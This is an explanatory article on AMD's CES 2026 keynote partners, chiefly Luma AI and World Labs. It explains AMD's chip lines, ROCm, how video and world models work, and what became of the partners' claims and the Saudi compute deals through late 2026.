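# AMD's partners at CES 2026 and its $150 million education commitment

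## What did AMD's partners say on stage at CES 2026?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs computer processors. It competes with Intel in main processors for PCs and servers, and with Nvidia, the market leader, in chips that train and run artificial intelligence. On 5 January 2026, AMD's chair and chief executive, Lisa Su, gave the opening keynote at CES, a consumer electronics trade show held in Las Vegas every January. For about two hours, she introduced products and brought customers on stage to describe their work with AMD hardware. They included eight companies with businesses ranging from video generation to lunar landers: Luma AI, World Labs, Liquid AI, AstraZeneca, Absci, Illumina, Generative Bionics and Blue Origin.

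Su divided the evening into chapters and began with the cloud. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, argued for more computing capacity. Amit Jain of Luma AI, which makes video-generating models, spoke next. In the chapter on PCs, Ramin Hasani presented Liquid AI's small language models. Fei-Fei Li of World Labs, whose software turns photographs into three-dimensional scenes, spoke in the chapter on gaming and content creation, although her demonstration ran on AMD's data-centre chips. Three speakers then shared a panel on health: Sean McClain of Absci, which designs drugs with generative AI, Jacob Thaysen of Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers, and Ola Engkvist of the drug company AstraZeneca. Daniele Pucci unveiled Generative Bionics' humanoid robot, and John Couluris talked about Blue Origin's Moon lander. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, joined Su for the last chapter,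 on science, in which she also mentioned a $150 million commitment to AI education.

The transcript in Rev's *AMD at CES 2026* is the fullest record of these remarks, but it mislabels the words of Hasani, McClain and Kratsios as Brockman's. ServeTheHome's *AMD CES 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* has the right names.

Su's own argument started from the number of people who use AI, which she put at more than a billion, up from a million around the launch of ChatGPT. She forecast more than five billion (within five years, according to ServeTheHome). Those users need computing capacity, and by her figures the world had about one zettaflop (10^21 calculations a second) in 2022 and more than 100 zettaflops in 2025. She wants to see more than 10 yottaflops, or 10,000 zettaflops, within another five years. She said demand is rising because the computing used to train a leading model has grown more than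 fourfold a year for a decade, and the number of tokens (the small units of text, image or video that a model processes) has grown a hundredfold in two years.

Su's forecast is less extreme than it sounds because it implies that growth will slow, though from a far larger base. A hundredfold rise over five years is about 2.5 times a year, compared with about 4.6 times a year for the hundredfold rise between 2022 and 2025. She did not say what the hardware would cost or where its electricity would come from.

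She also argued that AI will run everywhere, in data centres, laptops, robots and spacecraft, and that only AMD sells the full range of processors for all of them. How true that is depends on which processors one includes, since Intel also sells CPUs, GPUs and laptop chips with AI circuits, and Nvidia sells CPUs as well as GPUs. But the eight guest companies did fit her argument, because between them they use nearly every type of chip AMD makes.

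### The chips the partners use

A central processing unit (CPU) is a computer's general-purpose processor. It has a modest number of powerful cores, each able to follow a long, branching list of instructions. It runs the operating system, moves data and sends work to other chips. AMD sells CPUs for PCs under the name Ryzen and for servers under the name EPYC.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of relatively simple arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI very well, because a neural network's work consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can calculate each entry in the result without waiting for the others. Luma AI, World Labs and Absci talked about AMD's data-centre GPUs, which are called Instinct.

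Laptops can't power or cool a chip like that. Their processors increasingly include a neural processing unit (NPU), which does the same kind of arithmetic more slowly but uses only a few watts. Liquid AI tunes its models to run on the CPU, GPU and NPU in AMD's Ryzen AI laptop chips.

Illumina's DNA sequencers contain a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic circuits whose connections engineers can set after the chip leaves the factory. A CPU must read an instruction for each step of a calculation, but engineers can lay out a calculation on an FPGA as a fixed pipeline and stream data through it with no instructions to read. This is fast and uses little power, but the pipeline takes a lot of work to design, so it is worthwhile only in machines that repeat the same calculation constantly, as a DNA sequencer does.

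Generative Bionics and Blue Origin both named Versal, AMD's line of adaptive chips, which combine FPGA circuits, ordinary processor cores and AI units on one chip. A robot losing its balance or a spacecraft landing on the Moon cannot wait for a response from a distant data centre. Both need an onboard processor that always responds within a known time and draws little power.

How a customer uses these chips, whether for training or inference, matters as much as which chip it buys. In training, a program feeds examples to a model, measures how far the output is from the target, slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers), and repeats. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and they have to exchange results constantly. Inference is the use of the finished model, whose parameters stay fixed. Each user request takes a little computing, so a company pays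 for training once per model and for inference with every request.

Jain, Li and McClain spoke mainly about inference on AMD chips, which limits what their testimony shows. A finished model is much easier to move from one maker's chips to another's than a training run spread over thousands of GPUs. If Luma is happy with AMD for inference, that is good for AMD in a large and growing market, but it is hardly evidence that AMD chips can train the biggest models. Li said she hopes to train larger world models (AI models that generate or simulate a scene and how it changes) on AMD's later hardware.

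### ROCm, and what it costs to leave CUDA

Anyone who buys a GPU also adopts the software that drives it. Nvidia released its programming platform, CUDA, in 2007, and AI researchers have been writing code for it ever since. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, which is largely open source.

Most AI developers write for neither platform. They use PyTorch, a free framework that passes each operation to whichever platform the machine has, so their code moves to AMD with few changes. But companies that need speed write their own kernels, small programs that run on the GPU, and a CUDA kernel will not run on an AMD chip until someone translates it. They must then retune it, because the new chip has a different amount of memory and arranges its arithmetic units differently. A company with many such kernels has to pay for this engineering before it saves anything on hardware.

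Su said that PyTorch and other popular AI projects, which developers download more than 100 million times a month, run on Instinct without adaptation. That figure includes downloads for every make of chip, so it doesn't measure how many people use ROCm. Jain recalled that Luma's engineers had to do a lot of work when they started with AMD in 2024, but said that almost anything they can think of now runs straight away. Li said that part of World Labs' model was running on an AMD chip in under a week, and that a few more weeks of work made it more than four times faster. A customer comparing AMD with Nvidia should count the time it takes to make a program fast as well as the time it takes to get it running.

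By the summer AMD was using AI to lower this cost. *AAI 2026* (2026), the press release for AMD's July product launch, introduced ROCm.ai, which equips coding agents such as Claude and Codex to write and optimise software for AMD GPUs. It also announced a multiyear collaboration with Anthropic in which engineers will use Claude to speed up the development of ROCm itself. If an agent can translate and tune a kernel in an afternoon, Nvidia's long head start in software is worth much less. AMD did not say how much time its tools save.

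### The Instinct line, and how far Helios had got by December

A GPU works quickly only on a model that fits in its own memory, so memory is a useful way to compare the four Instinct chips discussed here, all of which speakers named at CES. The MI300X came out in December 2023 with 192 gigabytes, and a team of high-school students on stage had used it to train a robot arm. The MI325X followed in late 2024 with 256 gigabytes, and World Labs ran its model on it (Rev prints the name as "MI30025X"). AMD launched the MI355X in June 2025 with 288 gigabytes, and Absci was moving to it in January. The MI455X, which Su held up in public for the first time, has 432 gigabytes. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which is slightly too much for one MI300X but less than half the memory of an MI455X.

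Two chips related to the MI455X are meant for other buyers. The MI440X goes into ordinary eight-GPU servers that a company can install in an existing machine room, and the MI430X is for scientific computing, which needs greater numerical precision. The next series, the MI500, is due in 2027.

AMD designed the MI455X to work in large groups. Helios, the rack that Su had brought to Las Vegas, weighs nearly 7,000 pounds and holds 18 trays, each with four MI455X GPUs and one CPU. Fast links between the trays allow all 72 GPUs to work as one unit with 31 terabytes of memory, so customers can run models far too big for a single chip. Nvidia already sold racks of this kind, but AMD did not yet. Su told the audience that Helios was "exactly on track" to launch later in the year.

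AMD launched the MI455X and Helios in San Francisco on 23 July 2026 and said that Helios was in production. According to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026), shipments were to start by the end of September. *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (Singal, 2026) had already reported an early deployment at Microsoft. At the time of the launch, Meta was testing its workloads on Helios racks, and OpenAI expected to bring its own racks online from the fourth quarter.

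According to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), Su told analysts on 3 November that AMD had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. She said Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them. She did not say how many racks, and "online" can mean anything from a trial to full service. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were to begin shipping Helios systems before the end of the year. In mid-November AMD expanded the range again with the MI450X, a version of the GPU that has less memory but keeps the rack's throughput, according to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026).

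The evidence for the hardware's performance still comes mostly from AMD. In January Su promised up to ten times the performance of the MI355X. In July the company put the gain at 34 times, based on its own measurements and calculations with one DeepSeek model. It also claimed up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's competing rack, but that comparison is uncertain because AMD estimated the throughput and projected the hourly prices.

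Jain and Li had both said in January that they were looking forward to this generation of chips. Neither Luma nor World Labs was among the Helios customers that AMD named in July or that Su named in November, although the July list ended with "and others".

### The eight claims

The table gives each company's main claim as its speaker stated it in January 2026. "In use" means the speaker described something the company already did or had released, "under test" means engineers were trying it out, and "planned" means it was still to come.

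| Company | Speaker | AMD product | Status | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luma AI | Amit Jain, chief executive | Instinct GPUs | In use; expansion planned | 60% of inference runs on AMD; the partnership will grow about tenfold in 2026 |
| Liquid AI | Ramin Hasani, chief executive | Ryzen AI laptop chips | In use (released that day); next model planned | A model with 1.2 billion parameters, running on the device, follows instructions better than Gemini 2.5 Pro; LFM3 will follow later in 2026 |
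| AstraZeneca | Ola Engkvist, head of molecular AI | None named | In use | Generative AI delivers candidate drugs 50% faster; AMD helps to scale up the work |
| Absci | Sean McClain, chief executive | Instinct GPUs | In use; move to MI355X under way | The company can screen more than a million drugs in a day |
| Illumina | Jacob Thaysen, chief executive | FPGAs and EPYC CPUs | In use | Its sequencers depend on AMD chips every day to process their data |
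| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li, chief executive | MI325X GPU | Under test | Part of its model ran within a week, then became more than four times faster |
| Blue Origin | John Couluris, senior vice president | Versal II adaptive chip | Under test; flight planned | The flight computer has completed a simulated Moon landing; the lander will carry astronauts as early as 2028 |
| Generative Bionics | Daniele Pucci, chief executive | Ryzen AI Embedded and Versal AI Edge | Planned | Manufacture of its first commercial humanoid robot will begin in the second half of 2026 |

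Two entries in the product column are vague. Jain referred only to "AMD cards". Su had been more specific a few months earlier, when she presented AMD's results for the third quarter of 2025 and listed Luma among the users of the MI300 series, according to CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*. Engkvist did not mention a chip, and described the work with AMD as a way to handle AstraZeneca's large data sets.

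AMD invited all eight speakers. A company that tried Instinct GPUs and went back to Nvidia would not have been on that stage, so the keynote cannot show how often customers are satisfied. Su asked the speakers friendly questions, and some of them had financial ties to AMD. McClain mentioned that AMD had invested in Absci, and *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that AMD had agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion.

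The speakers did not explain on stage how they arrived at their figures. Su said that eight of the top ten AI companies use Instinct, up from the seven AMD had counted at its analyst day two months earlier, but she neither named the ten nor explained the ranking. Her boldest claim was that AMD would raise AI performance a thousandfold over four years with the MI500. A footnote to the press release for the keynote (AMD, 2026) describes this figure as a projection by AMD's engineers of peak theoretical performance, comparing an MI500 rack with an "MI300X platform", AMD's name for a board of eight GPUs. If the rack holds 72 GPUs, as Helios does, a factor of nine comes from counting more chips, and the gain per chip is about 111 times, which would still be enormous. The partners' figures had no footnotes, so readers cannot adjust them in the same way.

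The same release ends with a caution about forward-looking statements, including the "expected benefits from ecosystem partner collaboration". Every listed American company prints a similar caution. A 1995 law protects these companies from many investor lawsuits over failed forecasts, as long as they label the forecasts and name the risks. It does not protect false statements about the present. Readers also have reason to trust the two kinds of claim differently. A laboratory that owns an Illumina sequencer can check which chips are inside it, but in January 2026 nobody, including Pucci, could know whether a robot would leave the factory by December.

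## How does Luma AI use AMD chips, and has its planned expansion happened?

At CES, Amit Jain said that 60% of Luma AI's inference already ran on AMD GPUs and that the partnership would grow about tenfold in 2026. Luma was still using AMD chips to serve customers in July 2026. It had also agreed to buy 100 megawatts of AMD capacity in Saudi Arabia, but that project has fallen behind schedule. AMD now expects its newest GPUs to begin running there in the second half of 2027.

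### What Luma makes

Luma, a startup in Palo Alto, California, makes software that generates video clips from written descriptions or pictures. Advertising agencies, film studios and individual creators subscribe to it or connect their own programs to Luma's models.

Luma's main model at the time of CES was Ray3, released in September 2025 according to Luma AI's *News*, the company's dated index of announcements. Jain called it the first video model that reasons, meaning that it checks the quality of its planned output before producing a final result. He also called it the first to generate video in 4K resolution and high dynamic range, which captures a wider span of brightness than ordinary video. But three weeks after the keynote, Luma released an update, Ray3.14, and advertised it as "now with native 1080p video generation". A 4K frame has four times as many pixels as a 1080p frame, so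 a second program had probably enlarged Ray3's clips to reach 4K.

Ray3 Modify, released in December 2025, edits existing footage. Given a video of an actor in a plain room and pictures of a character or setting, the model generates a new video that follows the actor's movement and timing. Jain said this lets filmmakers do without elaborate sets.

He also showed Luma's unreleased multimodal agent, a program that plans a task, carries it out in several steps, and works with text, images, video and sound together. The agent took a script and proposed characters, places and shots, while a person chose among them and asked for changes. Jain said Luma was already using it heavily internally, and that it would give small teams the power of an entire Hollywood studio.

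Luma did release its agents, and by mid-April 2026 a South African agency, Boundless, had used Luma Agents to make a commercial for Mazda. In June Luma added Skills, which lets teams save and rerun a sequence of steps, and in November it made its tools available inside ChatGPT and Claude. In late November Luma's home page, *Luma is your creative partner*, listed agents that research, generate and refine across video, images, audio and text.

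The comparison with Hollywood is harder to support, because a car commercial is a much smaller job than a feature film and Luma's most ambitious film venture still uses a physical stage. In April, Luma and the production company Wonder Project opened Innovative Dreams, which combines generative AI with traditional filmmaking at a studio in Manhattan Beach, California. Its first project was a series about Moses for Wonder Project's subscription service on Amazon's Prime Video.

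As of late November, Luma's newest video model was Ray3.2, released in June, which lets users direct a clip frame by frame. The company has also moved towards robotics. Jain had predicted on stage that a home robot would run hundreds of simulations "in its head" before acting. In June, Luma started a laboratory where outside engineers can train robots on its software (Capelouto, 2026, *Luma AI launching robotics lab anyone can use*), but it does not build the robots.

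### How a video model turns a prompt into frames

Most video generators use a method called diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to real videos, and the model learns to estimate that noise. To generate a new video, the program reverses this process, starting from pure noise.

A text encoder first converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The program then fills a block with random numbers. This block represents the whole clip in compressed form, because working on every pixel directly would take far too much computation. The program divides the block into tokens, each of which represents a small patch of the picture over a few successive frames.

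Next, the model processes all the tokens together with the prompt and estimates how much of each one is noise. The program removes part of that noise and passes the result back to the model. These two steps repeat for perhaps a few dozen rounds. The early rounds settle the layout of the scene and the main movements, and the later ones fill in texture and detail. When the tokens are clean, a decoder expands them into full-size frames.

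The model has to process the whole clip at once because the frames must be consistent with each other. Someone who walks behind a tree should come out on the other side in the same coat. Video models usually do this with attention, which chatbots also use. Attention compares every token with every other token, so a clip twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

Jain said that Luma's newer models do "auto-regressive diffusion". Such a model generates a video in sections, using the earlier ones as it removes noise from the next. This lets it make longer videos, but it has to keep information about the earlier sections in the GPU's memory. That may be one reason Jain singled out the MI455X's memory when explaining why Luma wanted the chip.

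### Why the cost of a token matters so much

In Rev's transcript, Jain says a 10-second video is about 100,000 tokens and a chatbot's reply is 200 to 300. By those figures, the video has roughly 330 to 500 times as many tokens, fewer than the "thousands of times more tokens" he also said these workloads use.

Jain's figure of 100,000 tokens is plausible. A ten-second 1080p clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames of about 2 million pixels each, or about 500 million pixels in all. If each token covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, it represents 4,096 pixels, and the clip needs about 120,000 tokens. The exact number depends on how much a model compresses the video.

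A clip has 330 to 500 times as many tokens as a chatbot's reply, but the gap in computation is larger because a diffusion model processes all its tokens again in every round. Over 30 rounds, 100,000 tokens require 3 million token updates, which is 10,000 to 15,000 times the number of tokens in the reply. Attention widens the gap further, since 100,000 tokens form 10 billion pairs and 300 tokens form only 90,000.

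Other differences narrow the gap between video and chatbots. A leading chatbot may have a much larger model, which does more arithmetic for each token. It also writes its tokens one after another, and the GPU must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one, which can leave its arithmetic units idle. A video model works on all its tokens together, which keeps those units busy. A reply of 200 to 300 tokens is also short. Shortly before Jain came on, Greg Brockman had described AI agents that work on software for minutes or hours, and such a job can easily use more than 100,000 tokens. A video clip takes far more GPU time than a quick chatbot answer, but not necessarily more than an afternoon's work by a coding agent.

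Suppose, for illustration, that computing costs $1 per million tokens. A 250-token reply would then cost a fortieth of a cent, and a 10-second clip would cost 10 cents. People who make videos seldom keep the first attempt, and ten attempts would raise the cost of a usable clip to $1. Jain said that some customers were using Luma's models for 90-minute films. At ten attempts per clip, the 540 clips in a film of that length would cost $540. A chatbot company could give away short replies at this price, but Luma would quickly lose money if it gave away films.

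The cost of a token also limits how many customers Luma can serve. On a fixed GPU budget, halving that cost doubles the number of clips it can deliver. This is why Jain said there would be no way to meet the demand without good "inference economy".

He judged AMD by total cost of ownership (TCO), a company's total spending on its hardware, including purchase or rent, electricity and upkeep. He said AMD had helped Luma reach "some of the best TCO" it had ever seen, but he gave no figure and did not say which chips he was comparing. Another company might get a different result with the same GPUs because it might pay a different price for them. AMD had taken part in Luma's $900 million funding round two months earlier.

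Luma can also lower its costs by improving its models. It advertised Ray3.14 as four times faster and three times cheaper than before. Lisa Su said at CES that the MI355X had delivered up to three times the inference throughput of AMD's previous generation, so Luma claimed about as large a gain from one software update as AMD did from a new generation of chips. In November 2025, Luma had published Terminal Velocity Matching, a way to train models that remove noise in far fewer rounds. Luma reported a 25-fold speed-up over standard diffusion models with no loss of quality. If the models keep improving at this rate, Luma could produce many more videos without buying many more GPUs.

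### What "60%" and "ten times" leave out

Jain said that 60% of Luma's "rapidly growing inference workloads" ran on AMD cards. He did not say how large those workloads were, so the figure doesn't show how much AMD hardware Luma uses. He also did not say whether he was counting requests, tokens or hours of GPU time, which could give different percentages if Luma sends short jobs to one make of chip and heavy ones to another.

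The claim also covers only inference. If training took up half of Luma's computing and ran entirely on other makers' chips, AMD's share of the total would be 30%. Jain did not say which chips Luma uses for training. He said the MI455X would be essential for building Luma's world simulation models, but Luma did not have that chip yet.

He said the relationship began in early 2024, when he called Su because Luma needed computing power. The MI300X had been on sale for only a few months, so Luma was an early customer. It stayed with AMD through the first stretch of heavy engineering work, which is better evidence of satisfaction than a trial of a few weeks, because Luma had time to find the problems and could have left.

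Jain's forecast was vaguer. He said that in 2026 Luma was expanding the partnership to "about 10 times what we have done before". He could have meant the number of GPUs, the amount of computing power or the money Luma spends, which can grow at very different rates. If he meant computing power, and if the tenfold speed-up Su promised for the MI455X held for Luma's models, Luma could achieve most of that expansion by replacing its old cards with the same number of new ones.

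On 22 July 2026, six months after the keynote, Luma announced that it was running production inference, meaning work for customers, on AMD GPUs at TensorWave, an American cloud company that rents them out. The announcement concerned video-to-video generation, the kind of work that Ray3 Modify does, which Luma described as one of its most demanding pipelines. These jobs can require more computation than generating a clip from text because the model must also process the original footage. The announcement is the best evidence of what Luma did after the keynote, but one pipeline at one cloud company does not show that the partnership had grown tenfold.

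The 60% is now harder to interpret because Luma also offers other companies' models. In August it began offering two Chinese video models, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3. It added another, Kling 4.0, in October, according to the autumn entries in Luma AI's *News*. If the developers run these models on their own servers, a Luma customer who picks Kling uses none of Luma's GPUs. Luma could then gain many customers without needing more chips from AMD.

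### The 100 megawatts in Saudi Arabia

Jain did not say on stage where the additional GPUs would be. But Luma had already signed up for a large amount of AMD computing capacity with HUMAIN, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund established in May 2025. HUMAIN builds data centres and rents out their computing power. It also led Luma's $900 million funding round.

On 19 November 2025, AMD (2025) announced a joint venture with HUMAIN and Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, that planned to install up to 1 gigawatt of AI infrastructure by 2030. The industry measures data centres by their power supply because it limits how many chips they can hold. The venture would start operating in 2026, and its first phase would be 100 megawatts of MI450-series GPUs, AMD's name at the time for the generation that includes the MI455X.

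Tareq Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, told Reuters that Luma had contracted to buy the entire 100 megawatts and that construction had not begun (*AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture*). HUMAIN would lead the venture, while AMD and Cisco would hold minority stakes and share in its profits and losses.

One hundred megawatts would be a lot of computing for a startup. It could run roughly 25,000 to 50,000 current AI GPUs, assuming each needs 2 to 4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. If this was the tenfold expansion Jain had in mind, Luma was previously using about 10 megawatts of AMD computing, or a few thousand GPUs.

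The next report on the project came on 31 August 2026, when AMD (2026) said that MI355X systems were live in Saudi Arabia and serving HUMAIN's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". It did not give the number of systems. The venture's next phase would add up to 250 megawatts of MI400-series GPUs, which include the MI455X. Installation would begin in 2027, and the first capacity would come online in the second half of that year. The partners kept their target of 1 gigawatt by 2030, but mentioned neither Luma nor the original 100 megawatts.

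There are two likely explanations. The partners may have built some or all of the first phase with the older MI355X, which AMD launched in 2025, to avoid waiting for the new chips. In that case, Luma might already be using the Saudi systems. Or the partners may have made the 100 megawatts part of the 250 that start to arrive in 2027, in which case Luma has to wait at least six months longer than the original plan implied. Either way, they did not keep to the plan to open with 100 megawatts of the newest GPUs in 2026.

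That ambitious plan left little more than a year to build a data centre and relied on a chip that AMD did not ship in volume until the third quarter of 2026. The customers that had their first Helios racks online by November were all much larger than Luma.

It is unclear whether Luma still holds the contract for the 100 megawatts, but Luma and HUMAIN seem to be on good terms. In February Luma said it would open an office in Riyadh to speed up HUMAIN Create, their joint project to build AI models for the Arab world. In September Luma announced an Arabic version of its software, and in late November its home page still listed HUMAIN among the teams that use the software.

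HUMAIN also has other customers and suppliers. At the end of the summer, it agreed to build a 250-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with the American cloud company Together AI, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*, which treated this as separate from the AMD venture. In October, HUMAIN expanded its work with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Because HUMAIN rents out both AMD and Nvidia chips, Luma could get more computing power from Saudi Arabia without AMD selling any more GPUs.

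### Project Halo

On the day AMD announced the joint venture, Luma and HUMAIN announced Project Halo, a 2-gigawatt cluster of AI computers that HUMAIN would build in Saudi Arabia, with Luma AI as a customer. Its planned capacity was twenty times that of the joint venture's first phase. Martin (2025), in *Saudi firm backs US AI startup’s $900 million fundraise*, described Luma as the primary customer and reported Jain's claim that the cluster would be the largest of its type in the world. In its announcement, Luma gave no completion date and did not say whose chips Halo would use, so it would be wrong to count the 2 gigawatts as an order for AMD.

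Jain wanted Halo mainly to train world models. He said such a model should learn from a quadrillion tokens of video, images, sound and text, which he equated with humanity's collective digital memory. At his rate of 10,000 tokens per second of video, a quadrillion tokens would be about 3,200 years of footage. Training on that much would require an enormous cluster, although a company can build a useful world model with far less.

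HUMAIN's later plans don't include enough capacity for Halo to reach full size this decade. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reported in September that the company aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity across Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Even if HUMAIN gave Luma all its 2030 capacity, it would fall slightly short of the 2 gigawatts it promised for Halo alone. All the data centres in Saudi Arabia together had only 467 megawatts in early 2026.

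Money is another constraint. The sovereign wealth fund has told its companies to rely on it less, and HUMAIN is preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to raise $2.5 billion for a data centre fund. HUMAIN says its timetable is still on track despite the war between the United States and Iran. It could build Halo in stages and give Luma some capacity well before 2030, but on that timetable the full 2 gigawatts would not be available until the 2030s.

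## What did World Labs run on AMD chips?

World Labs ran its real-time frame model, which generates each new view of a scene as the user moves through it, on AMD's MI325X GPU. Fei-Fei Li said at CES that the model was working on the chip in under a week and became more than four times faster within a few more weeks. She gave no frame rates and did not compare the result with the Nvidia GPU that World Labs had designed the model for. She also said that Marble, the company's main product at the time, could use the MI325X.

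### What Li means by spatial intelligence

Li is a computer scientist best known for ImageNet, a huge database of pictures that, according to Oreskovic, helped make deep learning possible. She co-founded World Labs in 2024 to give machines spatial intelligence, the ability to understand three-dimensional space and act in it. She told the audience that they had used their own spatial intelligence that day to get through an airport and find their way around Las Vegas.

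World models learn from images and video, unlike language models, which learn from text. In an essay that Fortune (2026) quoted in June, Li wrote that world models learn things such as how light falls on a surface, how a garden would look from a new angle, and how objects respond to force. Marble handles light and viewpoint, but nothing in its scenes moves.

### How Marble turns photographs into a place

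Marble opened to the public on 12 November 2025. Users give it a written description, images, a short video or a rough layout of boxes and planes, and it produces a 3D scene they can move through. It can work from a single image or a set of two to eight photos, according to Scenario's *Marble by World Labs* (2026), a guide for people who use Marble through another company's design software.

Several photos make the task easier because the model can work out depth by comparing them. If the corner of a desk appears in two photos taken from different places, it must lie where the two lines of sight cross. With a single photo, the corner could be anywhere along one line of sight, so the model has to estimate its distance from patterns it learned in training, such as the usual height of a desk. Even with several photos, the true size of the room remains uncertain, because a perfect scale model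 of the room would look the same.

The photos offer no direct evidence of hidden surfaces, such as the back of a cupboard. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) acknowledges that the model must invent everything the input does not include. The model adds details that are plausible for that kind of room, and a photo from the other side replaces some of them with evidence. Marble is therefore better suited to designing an imaginary room than to surveying a real one.

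When World Labs previewed Marble, it did not explain how the model works, but TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models* (2025) points to the format of the exported scenes as a clue. Marble exports them as Gaussian splats, a large set of soft, semi-transparent particles, each with a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To draw a view, a program projects the particles onto the screen, sorts them by distance and blends those that overlap. If the nearest particle at a pixel is 60% opaque, it supplies 60% of the pixel's colour. A particle behind it that is 50% opaque supplies half of the remaining 40%, and whatever lies further back supplies the last 20%.

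Once Marble has created the particles, the AI model doesn't need to run again as the viewer moves around. The program redraws the same particles from each new angle, so a chair beside the door is still there when the viewer comes back. Rubloff, in *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model*, contrasted these stable scenes with generators that "re-invent geometry each time you move through them". A web browser can draw the particles, so Marble needs a data-centre GPU only while it builds or edits a scene.

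Splats look realistic, but they are soft particles and give a game character no solid floor to stand on, so Marble can also export triangle meshes, which most 3D software uses. It makes a crude mesh for calculating collisions and a detailed one that matches the look of the splats as closely as possible. It can also produce a video along a camera path the user chooses, and then add moving smoke, flames or water.

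World Labs says that the back of a table or the far corner of a room can be less crisp than the centre, and that parts of a scene can contain visual errors. Users can select a weak area and have Marble generate more detail there, or join several scenes into a larger one. The launch announcement included no measurements of how closely a scene matches the place in the photos.

### The office and the hotel

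Li first showed the CES audience a hobbit world that Marble had built from a handful of images. Over the holidays, her team had photographed AMD's Silicon Valley office with ordinary phones. Marble turned these photos into a 3D version of the office, with its windows, doors and furniture, and then redecorated it in several styles, including Li's favorite, Egyptian. The day before the keynote, the team had done something similar with the Venetian hotel in Las Vegas.

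The demonstrations showed that Marble needs no laser scanner or special camera, and that it can change a room's style while keeping its layout. Anyone could sign up for Marble and test this. But World Labs had prepared the scenes in advance, and the audience could not look behind the furniture. Li did not say how closely distances in the model matched those in the real office.

The scenes are also weak evidence about AMD's hardware, because the choice of GPU affects how quickly and cheaply Marble builds a scene but has little effect on how the scene looks. Li said only that the model "can use" the MI325X, so it is unclear whether the office on the screen was generated on one.

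She said that Marble can do in minutes what traditionally takes months. That is believable for a first draft of the scenery, but a developer still has to build the other things a finished game level needs, such as doors that open, objects that players can pick up and rules for what happens when they do.

### Why the frame model needs memory and speed

Li described the software that World Labs had moved to AMD as a real-time generative frame model. She almost certainly meant RTFM ("real-time frame model"), which the company had released as a research preview three months earlier.

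World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) explains that the model takes one or more images of a place and generates the view from a new camera position, one frame after another, without building a 3D scene. It uses autoregressive diffusion, as Luma's newer video models do. RTFM learned from videos how reflections and shadows change as the camera moves, so programmers did not have to write rules for them.

RTFM has no stored particles to redraw, so it can keep the world consistent only by referring to earlier frames. It converts each earlier frame into lists of numbers, called the KV cache, and uses attention to compare the new frame with them. The cache has to be in the GPU's memory when the model uses it. If the model kept every frame in use, the cache would grow as long as the user explored, and each new frame would take longer to generate than the last.

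World Labs estimated that generating an interactive 4K video at 60 frames a second with standard methods would take more than 100,000 tokens a second, ten times the rate Amit Jain gave for Luma's videos. The difference makes sense if Jain meant 1080p clips at 24 frames a second, because a 4K frame has four times as many pixels and 60 frames is 2.5 times as many as 24. Keeping an hour of the 4K video in context would take well over 100 million tokens. If each token took up 100 kilobytes of cache, 100 million would fill 10 terabytes, the memory of about 39 MI325X chips.

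RTFM avoids this by storing the camera's position and direction with every frame. When the user returns to a doorway, the program retrieves frames from around the doorway and leaves out those from the garden. This keeps the number of frames the model has to process manageable, however long the visit lasts. The model still generates the doorway afresh each time, so small details could change between visits, which cannot happen in a Marble scene.

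Speed matters because the user is waiting. At 60 frames a second, the GPU has less than 17 milliseconds for each frame, and the model cannot start on the next view until it receives the user's latest movement. A second GPU lets the company serve a second user, but it speeds up the first user's frames only if engineers can split each frame's work between the two chips.

The frame model, RTFM, could also be a much better source of business for AMD than Marble. RTFM uses a data-centre GPU for as long as someone is exploring, whereas Marble uses one only briefly to create a scene, which the user can then explore for hours on a laptop.

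### One week, then four times faster

The first part of Li's claim, that the model was running in under a week, is easy to believe. World Labs designed RTFM to run on a single Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. AMD's MI325X has 256 gigabytes, so the engineers did not have to shrink the model or split it between chips. If they wrote it in PyTorch, AMD's ROCm software could already run most of its operations.

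The fourfold gain is the tuned model's speed relative to World Labs' own first version on AMD. If the first version had taken 200 milliseconds to generate a frame, it would have shown a choppy 5 frames a second. The tuned model would then take 50 milliseconds per frame and show 20 frames a second, close to the 24 used in cinema. If the first version had run at 15 frames a second, the same gain would have brought it to 60.

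Li did not give RTFM's frame rate on the AMD chip, so Li's claim does not show how it compares with Nvidia's H100. If RTFM ran at 20 frames a second on the H100, an increase from 5 to 20 on AMD's MI325X would only match it, a poor result for a newer chip with more than three times the memory. An increase from 10 to 40 would also fit Li's claim, but would make the AMD version twice as fast as the H100.

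It is also unclear what she meant by "performance". If she meant the total number of frames from one GPU, the GPU could have served four users at 5 frames a second each, and none of them would have seen smoother movement. Or she may have timed only the neural network. If the network took 160 of the original 200 milliseconds and preparing the video for the user's screen took the other 40, making the network four times faster would cut the total to 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 frames a second, which is 2.5 times the original speed.

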